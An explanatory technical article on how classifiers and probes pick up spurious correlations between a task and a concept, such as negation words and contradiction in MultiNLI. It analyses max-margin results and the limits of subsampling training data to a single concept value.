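# Subsampling to remove spurious task-concept correlations when training and probing classifiers

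## Why a classifier uses a concept that is correlated with its task

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. It learns from anything that separates the labels, including properties that are unrelated to the task but happened to occur with one label in the collected data. This is called a spurious correlation, and a classifier that relies on one tends to fail on inputs where the correlation doesn't hold. One of the simplest remedies is to train on a subsample of examples that are alike in the unwanted property, so that the property can't help separate the labels. How well this works depends on why classifiers use such properties, and higher accuracy is only the most obvious reason.

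### Negation and contradiction

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined how the large datasets for this task were made. Crowd workers received a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each answer. A quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, and words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives a typical example, in which the premise describes a boy in a large pool and the hypothesis is "Nobody is in a pool". Every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was labeled a contradiction.

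A classifier can get many answers right using only such habits. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises they might contradict. It got 67% right on the SNLI dataset and about 53% on MultiNLI, where always giving the most common answer gets about 35%.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, reduced the MultiNLI task to deciding whether a sentence pair is a contradiction. The task label, y_m, is +1 if it is and −1 otherwise. The concept label, y_p, is +1 if the hypothesis contains one of the four negation words and −1 otherwise. In the classifier, an encoder, here the language model RoBERTa, turns the sentence pair into a vector z, called the representation, and a linear layer predicts the task label from z.

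The concept features, z_p, are the numbers in z that would change if someone added a negation word to the hypothesis or removed one. For simplicity, Kumar and colleagues count all the other numbers as task features, z_m. In a real network, nobody knows which numbers belong to which group.

A probe is another small classifier on the same representation z, trained to predict the concept label instead of the task label. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* describes the usual reasoning that if the probe does well, the encoder must have put information about the concept into z. But high accuracy only shows that z and the concept are correlated, not that the original model uses the concept.

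### The four groups and κ

Two labels with two values each give four groups of examples. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) lists the counts for a widely used training split of MultiNLI. With "entailment" and "neutral" merged into "no contradiction", they look like this:

| | Negation word | No negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 11,158 (majority) | 57,498 (minority) |
| No contradiction | 3,513 (minority) | 134,006 (majority) |

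Contradictions make up 76% of the examples with a negation word and 30% of those without one. The two cells that follow this pattern form the majority group, S_maj, and the two that break it form the minority group, S_min. A single cell in the minority group can still be larger than one in the majority group. For example, contradictions without a negation word belong to S_min, although there are five times as many of them as contradictions with one.

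To measure how strongly the labels go together, Kumar and colleagues use the predictive correlation κ, the share of examples in which the two labels agree:

κ = Pr(y_m · y_p > 0) = |S_maj| / (|S_maj| + |S_min|)

For the table above, κ is 145,164 / 206,175, or about 0.70. A value of 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means total correlation only if each label is evenly split. Here, a third of the examples are contradictions and only 7% contain a negation word, so even two unrelated labels would agree 64% of the time, and most of the 0.70 is not due to correlation. Kumar and colleagues set κ in their experiments by varying the sizes of the majority and minority groups.

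### When the concept raises accuracy

A classifier that can't interpret the text could answer "no contradiction" every time and be right on 66.7% of the examples in the table. If it answered "contradiction" whenever a negation word appeared and "no contradiction" otherwise, it would be right on 70.4%. A classifier that interprets the text imperfectly can also gain accuracy by using negation words where its prediction is uncertain, and training rewards it for doing so. If the task features don't determine every label and the concept helps predict some of the rest, the most accurate classifier on the training distribution uses the concept.

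A classifier that relies on a correlated concept makes more errors in the groups where the correlation fails. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, split MultiNLI into six groups, pairing each of the three answers with the presence or absence of negation. They trained BERT, an earlier language model of the same family as RoBERTa, in the standard way. Its test accuracy was 82.5% on average but 65.7% in the worst group. Its training accuracy was 99.9% even in the worst group, so training accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

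A probe can likewise predict a concept better by using task features that are correlated with it. Kumar and colleagues trained a task classifier for which negation was not useful, then probed its representation for negation. With κ at 0.5, the probe was right about half the time, as expected if the concept isn't there. The probe's accuracy rose as they increased κ, probably because it was using the task features, which had become good predictors of the concept label. Someone who saw only the high accuracy would have concluded that the model encodes negation.

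Using equal numbers of positive and negative examples doesn't prevent a classifier from relying on a correlated concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained linear probes on data balanced this way and found that they often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that accompany the concept they are meant to detect. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) treats this reliance as an unsolved problem for probes meant to monitor language models.

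### When the concept adds nothing to accuracy

Kumar and colleagues prove that a common kind of classifier can use the concept even when the task features determine every answer by themselves and the concept therefore cannot improve accuracy.

The classifier is linear and has maximum margin. It gives each point z a score w · z, where w is a vector of weights, and predicts the sign of the score. Its boundary is the set of points with score zero. The margin of a correctly classified point is its distance from the boundary, y(w · z) / ‖w‖, where y is the true label and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Maximum-margin training finds the weights that classify every training point correctly and keep the nearest points, called the margin points, as far from the boundary as possible.

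Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that ordinary logistic regression, trained by gradient descent on linearly separable data, converges very slowly to the direction of the maximum-margin classifier.

Lemma 3.1 of Kumar and colleagues concerns a probe. It assumes:

- The encoder is frozen, and the representation splits cleanly into task features and concept features, z = [z_m, z_p].
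- The concept features alone separate the concept labels perfectly with a linear boundary.
- Take the clean probe, meaning the maximum-margin probe that uses only z_p. On its margin points, the task features also separate the concept labels linearly.
- The representation is centred on zero, so that the boundary passes through the origin.

Under these conditions, the maximum-margin probe has the form w_p · z_p + w_m · z_m with w_m ≠ 0, so it uses the task features even though they are unnecessary.

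Lemma B.1 is the corresponding result for the main classifier. If the task features separate the task labels perfectly, and the concept features also separate them on the margin points of the clean task classifier, then the maximum-margin classifier gives some weight to the concept. In the running example, a classifier whose features could identify every contradiction correctly would still give some weight to negation words.

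### Four points

A case with one task feature and one concept feature is small enough to work out by hand. Write each point as (task feature, concept feature) and train a probe for the concept. The positive points are (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and the negative points are their mirror images, (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The sign of the concept feature gives the right answer every time. Because of the symmetry, only the distances of the two positive points need checking:

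| Weights (task, concept) | Distance of (1, 1) | Distance of (−1, 3) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (0.14, 0.99) | 1.13 | 2.83 | 1.13 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |

If the classifier uses only the concept feature, (1, 1) lies close to the boundary and (−1, 3) lies far from it. Shifting weight towards the task feature increases the distance from (1, 1) to the boundary and reduces the distance from (−1, 3). The smallest distance is largest when the two weights are equal, and all four points then lie √2 from the boundary.

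Accuracy on these four points is 100% in every row, so it doesn't reveal the error that the equal-weight probe makes on a new point at (−1, 0.5). The new point's concept feature is positive, so the concept is present, but the probe adds the two numbers, gets −0.5 and predicts that the concept is absent.

The general proof works the same way. It starts from the clean classifier and shrinks its weights by a factor α slightly below 1. It then adds a direction in the other features, with weight proportional to √(1 − α²), so that the total length of w stays the same. Shrinking the weights moves the margin points closer to the boundary by an amount proportional to 1 − α. The new direction can move every one of them away by an amount proportional to √(1 − α²), because by assumption the other features separate those points correctly. For α close to 1, the gain is far larger than the loss. In the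 second row of the table, α is 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and the gain is 0.14. Points further out may move closer to the boundary, but they start beyond the margin, and a small enough change keeps them there. So some classifier always has a larger margin than the clean one, which means the clean one can't be the max-margin classifier.

### How much the condition on margin points asks for

If (−1, 3) is moved to (−1, 1), and its mirror image is moved to match, the effect disappears. Both positive points are now margin points, and any tilt that increases the margin of one reduces the margin of the other. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, were puzzled that the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature when the data lie on the four corners of a rectangle, however unequal the counts, because this arrangement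 seems a fair abstraction of a spurious correlation. Kumar and colleagues show that the condition on the margin points is necessary for the effect when the feature that should determine the label is a single number.

The number of points in each group does not matter in the four-point example either. If the task label is the sign of the task feature, each of the four groups contains exactly one point, so κ is 0.5. The labels are uncorrelated, but the probe still uses the task feature. Adding a hundred copies of (1, 1) would raise κ close to 1 without moving the boundary. κ is a proxy for the lemma's condition that researchers can compute without knowing which features are which, but it does not always track that condition.

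In real data, the concept and the task label are probably correlated more often than not. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a maximum-margin classifier needs larger weights the more examples it has to fit. When a spurious feature already classifies the majority group, the proper features only have to classify the few minority examples, which takes smaller weights and so allows a larger margin. They call this a geometric skew. To test it, they took linearly separable representations of handwritten digits in two classes and added a "colour" feature, varying how often it agreed with the class. The stronger the correlation in training, the worse the classifier did when they reversed it. Lemma 3.1 generalises their theorem, since it doesn't require the spurious feature to be two-valued or rely on the observation about growing weights.

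In a representation with hundreds of dimensions, the lemma's condition may hold by accident, without any correlation in the data. If the task features have more dimensions than there are margin points, some direction will nearly always separate those points, whatever their labels. The lemma also shows only that the weight isn't zero, and a tiny weight may do no harm.

A classifier can rely on a shortcut because it is large, even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built data in which one number equals the label exactly. A second number, the shortcut, is ten times as large and agrees with the label in sign 90% of the time, and 298 more numbers are noise. A linear model trained with the standard loss on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly. On test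 data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, the model scored below 40%, worse than chance. It had used the shortcut for the majority of training examples and fitted the exceptions by memorising their noise. The paper also proves that the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature when the shortcut is large enough, the exceptions few enough and the noise high-dimensional enough.

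### Short training, other losses, trainable encoders

Lemma 3.1 describes the classifier that training approaches if it runs forever. When training stops earlier, the number of examples in each group also matters. Nagarajan and colleagues ran gradient descent for a finite time on the four-corner data, where the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. At the start, every example contributes about equally to the gradient, so the net update to the spurious weight is proportional to 2κ − 1. Later updates would reverse this, but they shrink as the loss falls, so the reversal takes exponentially long. The researchers also trained neural networks after duplicating majority examples until they outnumbered minority examples ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, but these networks relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained without the duplicates.

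A different loss can help. Puli and colleagues propose losses that push all points towards the same margin instead of letting the margins of easy points keep growing. They prove that, on their own data, a linear classifier with equal margins everywhere, trained on more examples than there are dimensions, uses only the perfect feature. However, this result depends on that feature having the same strength in every example. In the four-point case above, the linear probe with equal margins is the one that weights both features equally.

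The larger omission is the frozen encoder, which Kumar and colleagues name as a limitation of their theory. (Their experiments train the encoder too.) When the encoder can change, the concept may affect which features come into being at all. The theory here is recent and still covers toy cases:

- *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of network training, that the spurious feature is learned faster than the proper one in the early stages.
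- *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task whose real signal lies in a combination of two inputs, next to a simpler spurious feature. The spurious feature competes with the signal and eventually suppresses it.
- *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained a three-layer network on data with a complex feature that settles the label completely and a simple one with a correlation strength of 0.9. With stochastic gradient descent the network relied heavily on the simple feature. With Adam, another common optimiser, it did so less and scored higher on the test.

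None of these results, with or without a frozen encoder, measures how much accuracy a particular classifier loses by relying on a particular concept. BERT may have scored 65.7% on its worst group because negation words misled it, or because those examples are hard. Sagawa and colleagues raised the worst group's accuracy to 77.7% by minimising the loss of whichever group was doing worst and stopping the training early, so some of the shortfall was avoidable. They could not tell how much of the rest was avoidable, because that requires a comparison with the accuracy that is possible without the concept.

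## Training on examples that share one concept value

One way to get that comparison is to train a second classifier on examples that all have the same concept label. The idea comes from *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), which used such samples to study what a model encodes when a property does not help with its task. Kumar and colleagues adapted it to produce a clean classifier.

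### The procedure

1. Give every example a concept label. For negation in MultiNLI, a program can search each hypothesis for the four words.
2. Choose one of the two concept values.
3. Keep only the examples with that value.
4. Train the classifier on them in the usual way, to predict the task label.
5. Measure its accuracy on examples held out from training.

Kumar and colleagues kept only the MultiNLI examples without negation words. They also restricted two collections of tweets to one concept value each. In the first, where the task is to tell whether a tweet mentions another user and the concept is the author's gender, they kept only tweets by women. In the second, where the task is to tell positive from negative sentiment and the concept is the author's race, they kept only tweets labelled as coming from non-Hispanic white authors.

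Researchers test the resulting classifier in two ways. Ravichander and colleagues require the test examples to have the same concept value as the training examples. Kumar and colleagues measure the clean classifier's accuracy on the minority group, which includes non-contradictions with a negation word. The classifier has never seen such examples, so its accuracy on them depends on how it handles a feature that never varied in its training data.

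The argument for the procedure is that a constant label carries no information about anything. The mutual information between two labels measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(y_m; y_p) = Σ p(y_m, y_p) · log [ p(y_m, y_p) / (p(y_m) · p(y_p)) ]

If every example has y_p = −1, then p(y_p) is 1 and p(y_m, y_p) equals p(y_m). The fraction is therefore 1 for both task labels, so its logarithm is 0 and the sum is 0. This is true however strongly the labels were correlated in the full data.

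Zero mutual information means that a classifier trained on such a sample can't lower its training error by using the concept. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the classifier cannot use the concept, which is too strong. Zero mutual information doesn't determine how the classifier will respond to examples with the other concept value, and it concerns the concept label, whereas the classifier's input contains the concept features.

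### How much data is left

Take 1,000 examples with both labels evenly split and κ = 0.9:

| | Concept present (+1) | Concept absent (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Task label +1 | 450 | 50 |
| Task label −1 | 50 | 450 |

Keeping one concept value leaves 500 examples, and 90% of them are in one class. A classifier that gave the same answer every time would be right on 90% of this sample. Discarding examples from the larger class until the classes are equal leaves 50 of each, or 100 in total. (Taking 50 examples from all four groups instead would leave 200.)

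Keeping only the examples with one concept value reduces n examples with evenly split labels to n/2, and equalising the classes as well reduces them to n(1 − κ). At κ = 0.99, only 10 of 1,000 examples would remain. At κ = 1, every remaining example has the same task label, so a classifier cannot learn the task from them.

Weighting examples is an alternative to discarding them. If each of the 50 examples in the smaller class counts nine times, all 500 stay in the sample and the classes have equal influence, but the classifier still has only 50 different examples from which to learn the smaller class.

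Real datasets differ a lot in how much they leave. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists group counts for MultiNLI and for two image datasets that researchers often use to study spurious correlations. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the concept is gender. In Waterbirds the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the concept is the background, which may be land or water. The table shows what each choice of concept value would leave:

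| Value kept | Examples | Share of the smaller class | Left after equalising classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, no negation word | 191,504 | 30% | 114,996 |
| MultiNLI, negation word | 14,671 | 24% | 7,026 |
| CelebA, women | 94,509 | 24% | 45,760 |
| CelebA, men | 68,261 | 2% | 2,774 |
| Waterbirds, land background | 3,554 | 1.6% | 112 |
| Waterbirds, water background | 1,241 | 15% | 368 |

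Ravichander and colleagues kept the concept value with the most examples. In Waterbirds, that rule would select land backgrounds, even though water backgrounds leave three times as many examples after the classes are balanced. It is better to choose the value whose smaller class has the most examples.

The data may also limit which concept value can be kept. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) uses a version of MultiNLI with 50,000 training pairs, half of them contradictions. Only 638 of the 25,000 non-contradictions contain a negation word. Keeping only the examples with negation and equalising the classes would therefore leave at most 1,276 examples, which isn't much for fine-tuning a large language model.

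### Why the classifier may still react to the concept

Suppose the encoder is frozen and the concept has a feature of its own, which is +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. A linear classifier computes the score

s = w_m · z_m + w_p · z_p + b

The last term, b, is the bias, a number added to every score regardless of the input. In a sample without the concept, z_p is −1 every time, so the score becomes

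s = w_m · z_m + (b − w_p)

The concept feature now acts as a second bias. Training can determine the offset t that fits the sample, but any values of b and w_p with b − w_p = t fit it equally well.

What decides between the pairs is usually the penalty on large weights, which many training methods add to the loss. If it applies equally to both numbers, training minimises b² + w_p² subject to b − w_p = t. Substituting w_p = b − t gives b² + (b − t)², which is smallest at

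b = t/2 and w_p = −t/2

On the training examples, the two parts add up to the required offset, t. On an example with the concept, z_p is +1, so the offset is b + w_p = t/2 − t/2 = 0, even though only the concept has changed.

Leaving out the penalty, as Sagawa and colleagues did when they fine-tuned BERT, doesn't solve this. The gradient for w_p is the gradient for b multiplied by z_p, which is −1, so gradient descent always moves the two numbers by equal amounts in opposite directions. If both start at zero, they again end at t/2 and −t/2.

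### Class skew creates an offset

For the classifier to react to the concept in this way, t has to be different from zero, and an uneven class split makes it so. The score in logistic regression estimates the log-odds of task label +1. By Bayes' rule, these are the evidence from the task features plus the log of the ratio between the class sizes. With 50 examples in one class and 450 in the other, the second part is

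t = ln(50/450) ≈ −2.2

With a light penalty, b is then about −1.1 and w_p about +1.1. If a sentence pair's task features contribute 1.0 towards contradiction, its score without a negation word is 1.0 − 2.2 = −1.2, and the classifier predicts "no contradiction". With a negation word, b and w_p cancel, the score is 1.0, and the prediction becomes "contradiction". Adding a negation word therefore changes the prediction in the direction of the original correlation, even though no hypothesis in the training set contained one.

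The effect is about half as large as in a classifier trained on all the data, where the offset would be −2.2 without the concept and +2.2 with it, a difference of 4.4 instead of 2.2. The skew is milder in the unmodified MultiNLI dataset, where contradictions make up 30% of the examples without negation words. There, t is about −0.85, and a negation word would multiply the estimated odds of a contradiction by 2.3.

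One repair is to penalise w_p but not b. The penalty is then smallest when b = t and w_p = 0, so the classifier ignores the concept. However, it also applies the offset of −2.2 to examples with the concept, where contradictions are nine times as common as non-contradictions. The other repair is to equalise the classes before training, which removes the offset caused by the skew.

A small model shows how much this matters for the accuracy estimate. Suppose there is one task feature, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 around +1 for contradictions and around −1 for everything else, whether or not the concept is present. The best classifier that doesn't use the concept puts its boundary at zero and is right 84% of the time in all four groups. With enough data, classifiers trained only on examples without negation get the following accuracies:

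| Training | Contradiction, no negation | No contradiction, no negation | Contradiction, negation | No contradiction, negation | Average of the two minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in one class, both weights penalised | 46% | 98% | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| 90% in one class, bias not penalised | 46% | 98% | 46% | 98% | 72% |
| Equal classes | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The minority groups are the first and fourth columns. The same procedure estimates the accuracy a classifier can reach on these groups without the concept as 65%, 72% or 84%, depending on how the bias and the classes are treated. Only the 84% estimate is correct. Kumar and colleagues' method holds the concept label constant but not the class proportions, so anyone who uses it has to handle those separately.

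Equal class sizes aren't always enough either. If the task feature is centred on 3 for contradictions and on 1 for the rest, the boundary should be at 2. The score is then 2z_m − 4, so t is −4 even though the classes are the same size. If the penalty splits this offset, it becomes zero for examples with the concept, and their boundary moves to 0. The classifier would then label as contradictions 84% of the non-contradictions that contain a negation word.

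Subtracting the sample's average from every representation avoids this. The concept feature is then 0 throughout the sample, so its weight receives no gradient and stays at zero if it starts there. An example with the concept has a centred feature of 2, but with a weight of zero the feature doesn't affect the score.

All of this assumes that the concept has its own feature, which a real encoder doesn't guarantee. Kumar and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which the task is to tell whether a sentence contains number words, and the concept is the sentence's length, which they increased by adding the word "pad" ten times. Their encoder adds up fixed word vectors, so padding a sentence adds 10 · v_pad to its representation, where v_pad is the vector for "pad". This changes a linear classifier's score by 10 · (w · v_pad), where w is the classifier's weight vector. Training on unpadded sentences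 chooses w to separate number words from other words. Nothing in this training requires w to be orthogonal to v_pad, so padding will probably change the score even though the classifier never saw it in training. Neither equal classes nor centring prevents this. With a fine-tuned encoder, the effect of an unseen concept value also depends on what the encoder learned before training on the task.

### When the result estimates the best accuracy without the concept

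Even a classifier that ignores the concept completely gives the right estimate only under further conditions. Write A_v(f) for the accuracy of a rule f on examples with concept value v, where f sees only the task features. The best accuracy without the concept is that of the single rule that does best over both values:

max_f [ P(−1) · A_−1(f) + P(+1) · A_+1(f) ]

Training and testing on the same single concept value estimates a different quantity, max_f A_−1(f), which is the best accuracy a rule can reach when it is chosen knowing that the concept is absent. The two quantities are equal if the same rule is best at both concept values and works equally well at both. Three conditions are together sufficient for this.

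**Within each class, the task features should have the same distribution whether or not the concept is present.** It isn't enough for the same rule to be best at both values, because examples without negation words might be easier, and the right rule would then be more accurate on them than it is overall.

**The class proportions match those of the population of interest.** In the model above, the classifier trained on the skewed sample gets 93% right on further examples from that sample. When the classes are evenly split, the best accuracy without the concept is 84%. Most of the 93% is due to the skew, since nine out of ten examples belong to one class.

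**Enough examples remain.** The formula describes the best possible rule, and a network fine-tuned on 100 examples will usually perform well below it. Estimates from small samples therefore tend to be too low, in addition to having sampling error.

The estimate also depends on the encoder and the training method, since a better model might do better without the concept.

Ravichander and colleagues set a related requirement for their samples, that the property should be a function of the input but not of the task decision. It isn't clear that negation meets this requirement.

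### When the concept changes the right answer

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, describes a toy model in which negation affects a sentence's sentiment but is not correlated with it. Each sentence has a subject, a verb phrase and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". Negating the verb phrase ("wasn't") reverses the sentiment. If half the sentences in each class are negated, both negation and the adjective are statistically independent of the sentiment label.

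With negation as the concept, applying the procedure to this model keeps only the sentences without negation. The adjective determines the sentiment in all of them, so a classifier can reach 100% accuracy on held-out sentences of the same kind. On negated sentences it gets 0%, because it classifies "wasn't delicious" as positive. Over the whole population, the adjective alone is uninformative, so the best accuracy without access to negation is 50%, which the 100% figure overstates by 50 points.

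The error is smaller when the concept is rare. If 10% of the sentences in each class are negated, a rule that uses only the adjective is right 90% of the time, although its accuracy on the sample is still 100%.

In natural language inference, the correct label can depend on negation. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Removing the "not" removes the contradiction. To estimate how often changing a feature changes the label, they took 20 randomly chosen examples, had a language model replace the feature with a plausible alternative, and judged the new labels themselves. The estimated probability of a change was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for punctuation. With only 20 examples,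 these estimates are rough, but the gap between negation and punctuation is unlikely to be due to chance.

The correlation between negation and contradiction in MultiNLI has two sources. Crowd workers tended to use negation when writing contradictions, and negation also helps make one sentence contradict another. The procedure is meant to remove the correlation due to the first source, but keeping only examples with the same concept label also removes the correlation due to the second.

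Joshi and colleagues also in effect tested whether a classifier trained on examples with one concept value works on examples with the other. They trained RoBERTa-large on one group, with equal numbers of examples from each class, and tested it on the other group. For punctuation, they had added "!!" to some MultiNLI hypotheses, mostly those labeled "neutral". A model trained only on examples with "!!" did about as well on examples without it. For word overlap, the premise contained more than 80% of the hypothesis's words in one group and less than 20% in the other. Models trained on the high-overlap group did poorly on the low-overlap group, especially when the correct label was entailment.

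Their explanation is that the two groups require different skills. A high-overlap example may only require knowing that "the whole week" and "the entire week" mean the same thing, while a low-overlap example may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. The result didn't carry over between the groups even though word overlap was uncorrelated with the label in training.

They did not run this test for negation, but anyone with enough data can. The test involves training one classifier at each concept value, with classes of equal size, and testing both classifiers at both values. If all four accuracies are close, that supports reading any of them as the accuracy without the concept. If a classifier does much worse at the value it wasn't trained on, either the task differs between the values or the classifier is responding to the concept through its bias. Centring the representation helps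 to distinguish these two cases. Equal accuracies aren't proof, since two errors can cancel. At high κ, one of the two samples may also be too small to train on.

A statistical test can't replace knowledge of the task when deciding whether a concept is spurious. Eisenstein argues that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without that knowledge. The toy model supports this argument because its negation concept passes every test of independence from the label.

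### What a binary label leaves in the sample

A binary concept label treats all examples with the same value as alike. *Mind the GAP* gives an example of a contradiction "without negations" whose hypothesis is "residents are stuck here but they can't go anywhere else", which counts as free of negation because "can't" isn't one of the four negation words. A classifier trained on this sample can still learn that "can't" and "not" often go with contradiction. RoBERTa already learned from pretraining on ordinary text that such words resemble "never" and "nobody", so the association may well extend to the words that the sample left out.

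Keeping only the examples with negation has the same problem. "Nobody" and "nothing" both count as negation, but hypotheses use them differently. In the same list, "It's better than nothing" is a neutral hypothesis, while "Nobody is in a pool" contradicts a premise about a boy in one. Whichever concept value is kept, the concept label has zero mutual information with the task label, but the concept features still have some.

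Examples with the same label can also differ in difficulty. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on two sets of non-entailments that both had high word overlap. Its accuracy was 93.6% on examples from MultiNLI and 56.2% on examples from HANS, a test set built to include constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive. A classifier's accuracy on one sample of examples that share a concept value may therefore be very different from its accuracy on other examples with the same value.

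### When concept labels are wrong

Some concept labels are close to certain, such as whether a sentence contains the word "never", but others are guesses. Kumar and colleagues used gender labels from annotators who looked at the names and LinkedIn photographs of 436 Twitter users and dropped the unclear cases. A program assigned the race labels based on the words in the tweets and where they came from. Ravichander and colleagues labelled grammatical properties with a parser, whose labels matched those of an existing benchmark 88% to 89% of the time.

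Errors at that rate can undo the procedure. Take the 1,000 examples from before, with κ = 0.9, and suppose that 10% of the concept labels are wrong at random. The examples labelled "concept absent" are then:

| | Concept really absent | Concept really present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task label +1 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Task label −1 | 405 | 5 | 410 |

Half the examples with task label +1 contain the concept, compared with about one in 80 of the other examples. Equalising the classes makes the problem worse, because it discards mostly examples without the concept. With 90 examples from each class, a classifier that used only the concept would be right 74% of the time. The effect is this strong because the mislabelled examples come from the large group in which the concept and the task label agree.

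Other methods can tolerate less accurate concept labels. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes in place of gender. Their method, which minimises the worst group's loss, still reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the true groups, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% for standard training. It keeps all the data and doesn't need any group to contain only one gender. By contrast, a sample of only people without lipstick would still contain many women, so gender would still help to predict hair colour.

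### Other attributes that go with the concept

Fixing one concept leaves other shortcuts in place. *UNMASK* (2026) distinguishes attributes that correlate with the label in the data from those a trained model uses, which may be only some of them. A classifier that can no longer use negation to predict the label may instead rely on an attribute that the original classifier did not use, such as word overlap. Its accuracy therefore estimates what is possible without negation but with every other shortcut still available.

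Holding the concept value fixed also removes the correlation between the task label and any attribute that predicts the label only because it occurs with the concept. If an attribute is also correlated with the label for other reasons, that correlation remains.

Keeping only examples without the concept also removes any attribute that occurs only with the concept, even if the task needs it. For example, "Nobody but the driver was hurt" means that the driver was hurt, and a classifier has to understand "nobody but" to judge what contradicts the sentence. A sample of hypotheses without negation words contains no such sentences. If a classifier trained on that sample fails on them, the failure reflects the missing examples, and a classifier trained on more varied data might do better without relying on negation as a shortcut.

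## What a model still encodes when the concept cannot help it

When all training examples share one concept value, the concept can't help the model do the task, but this doesn't remove the concept from the model's representation. For example, an encoder can still record whether negation words are present even if the classifier doesn't use them. Ravichander and colleagues showed this using samples in which the concept is constant, which they called control datasets. They were questioning the common assumption that if a probe can detect a property, the encoder relies on that property to do its task.

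### Holding tense constant

The study covered three grammatical properties: the tense of the main verb, and the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the direct object. Ravichander and colleagues kept the MultiNLI pairs in which premise and hypothesis both had the chosen value:

| Property held constant | Value | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all of MultiNLI) | – | 392,702 | 20,000 |
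| Tense | past | 69,652 | 1,678 |
| Subject number | singular | 102,452 | 2,584 |
| Object number | singular | 43,178 | 1,060 |

They trained four encoders on each sample. The simplest adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence. The other three are BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence in both directions and produce a vector for each word. BiLSTM-Last uses the last of these vectors as the sentence vector, and the other two use the average or the maximum. All four start from GloVe word vectors, which were pretrained on other text, and adjust them during training. Each encodes the premise and hypothesis separately, and further layers compare the two sentence vectors and choose an answer.

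The probe is a small network that receives one sentence vector, and guessing would be right half the time. It can't succeed by memorising that "walked" is past tense, because the words that indicate the property differ between its training and test sentences.

### Why the samples need equal size

Training a model on only the past-tense pairs in MultiNLI removes variation in tense, but it also cuts the number of training examples by 82%. To separate the two effects, Ravichander and colleagues trained a second model on a random sample of the same size, in which tense varies. They tested both models on past-tense pairs.

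The results also show what would have gone wrong without this step. The tense probe was 74.6% accurate on the BiLSTM-Last encoder trained on all of MultiNLI, but 80.4% accurate on the one trained on the small random sample. Across the three BiLSTMs and three properties, training the encoder on more data always lowered probe accuracy, by up to 9.7 points. Longer training on the task probably overwrites some of the grammatical information in GloVe. Anyone who had compared the past-tense model, at 78.4%, with the full-data model would have concluded that hiding the contrast between tenses made the encoder represent tense better.

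With equal sizes, the BiLSTM-Last results are as follows, in percent:

| Property | Task accuracy, random sample | Task accuracy, property constant | Probe accuracy, random sample | Probe accuracy, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 61.08 | 63.89 | 80.43 | 78.44 |
| Subject number | 64.20 | 66.18 | 81.52 | 78.90 |
| Object number | 62.26 | 66.04 | 72.65 | 72.82 |

Across all four encoders and three properties, holding the property constant lowered probe accuracy by 0.8 points on average. Accuracy fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, so holding the property constant may have removed a little information, although this is hard to tell from chance with one figure per model. The probe could still find most of the information. Task accuracy rose in eleven of the twelve comparisons, probably because the constant-concept models were trained and tested on the same kind of pairs.

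Tense was not perfectly constant within the samples, however, because the parser that supplied the labels makes mistakes. If 11% of the tense labels are wrong, and errors are independent and equally common for both tenses, about a fifth of the pairs labelled past tense contain at least one mislabelled sentence. The labels also cover only the main verb, so "He said that she is ill" counts as past tense. The encoder was therefore still trained on both tenses, and the difference between them may have helped somewhat in training.

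### Where the information came from

When an encoder starts from GloVe vectors, a probe can detect information learned in GloVe's pretraining as well as in the task under study. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also trained the same models on MultiNLI starting from random word vectors. The tense probe's accuracy fell from 74.6% to 63.0% for BiLSTM-Last, and from 83.7% to 60.1% for the encoder that adds up word vectors, because much of what the probes had found came from pretraining.

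They then repeated the size-matched comparison with random word vectors. Every probe was right between 61% and 71% of the time, and holding the property constant made no consistent difference. For tense and BiLSTM-Last, accuracy was 62.9% with the property held constant and 63.9% when it varied.

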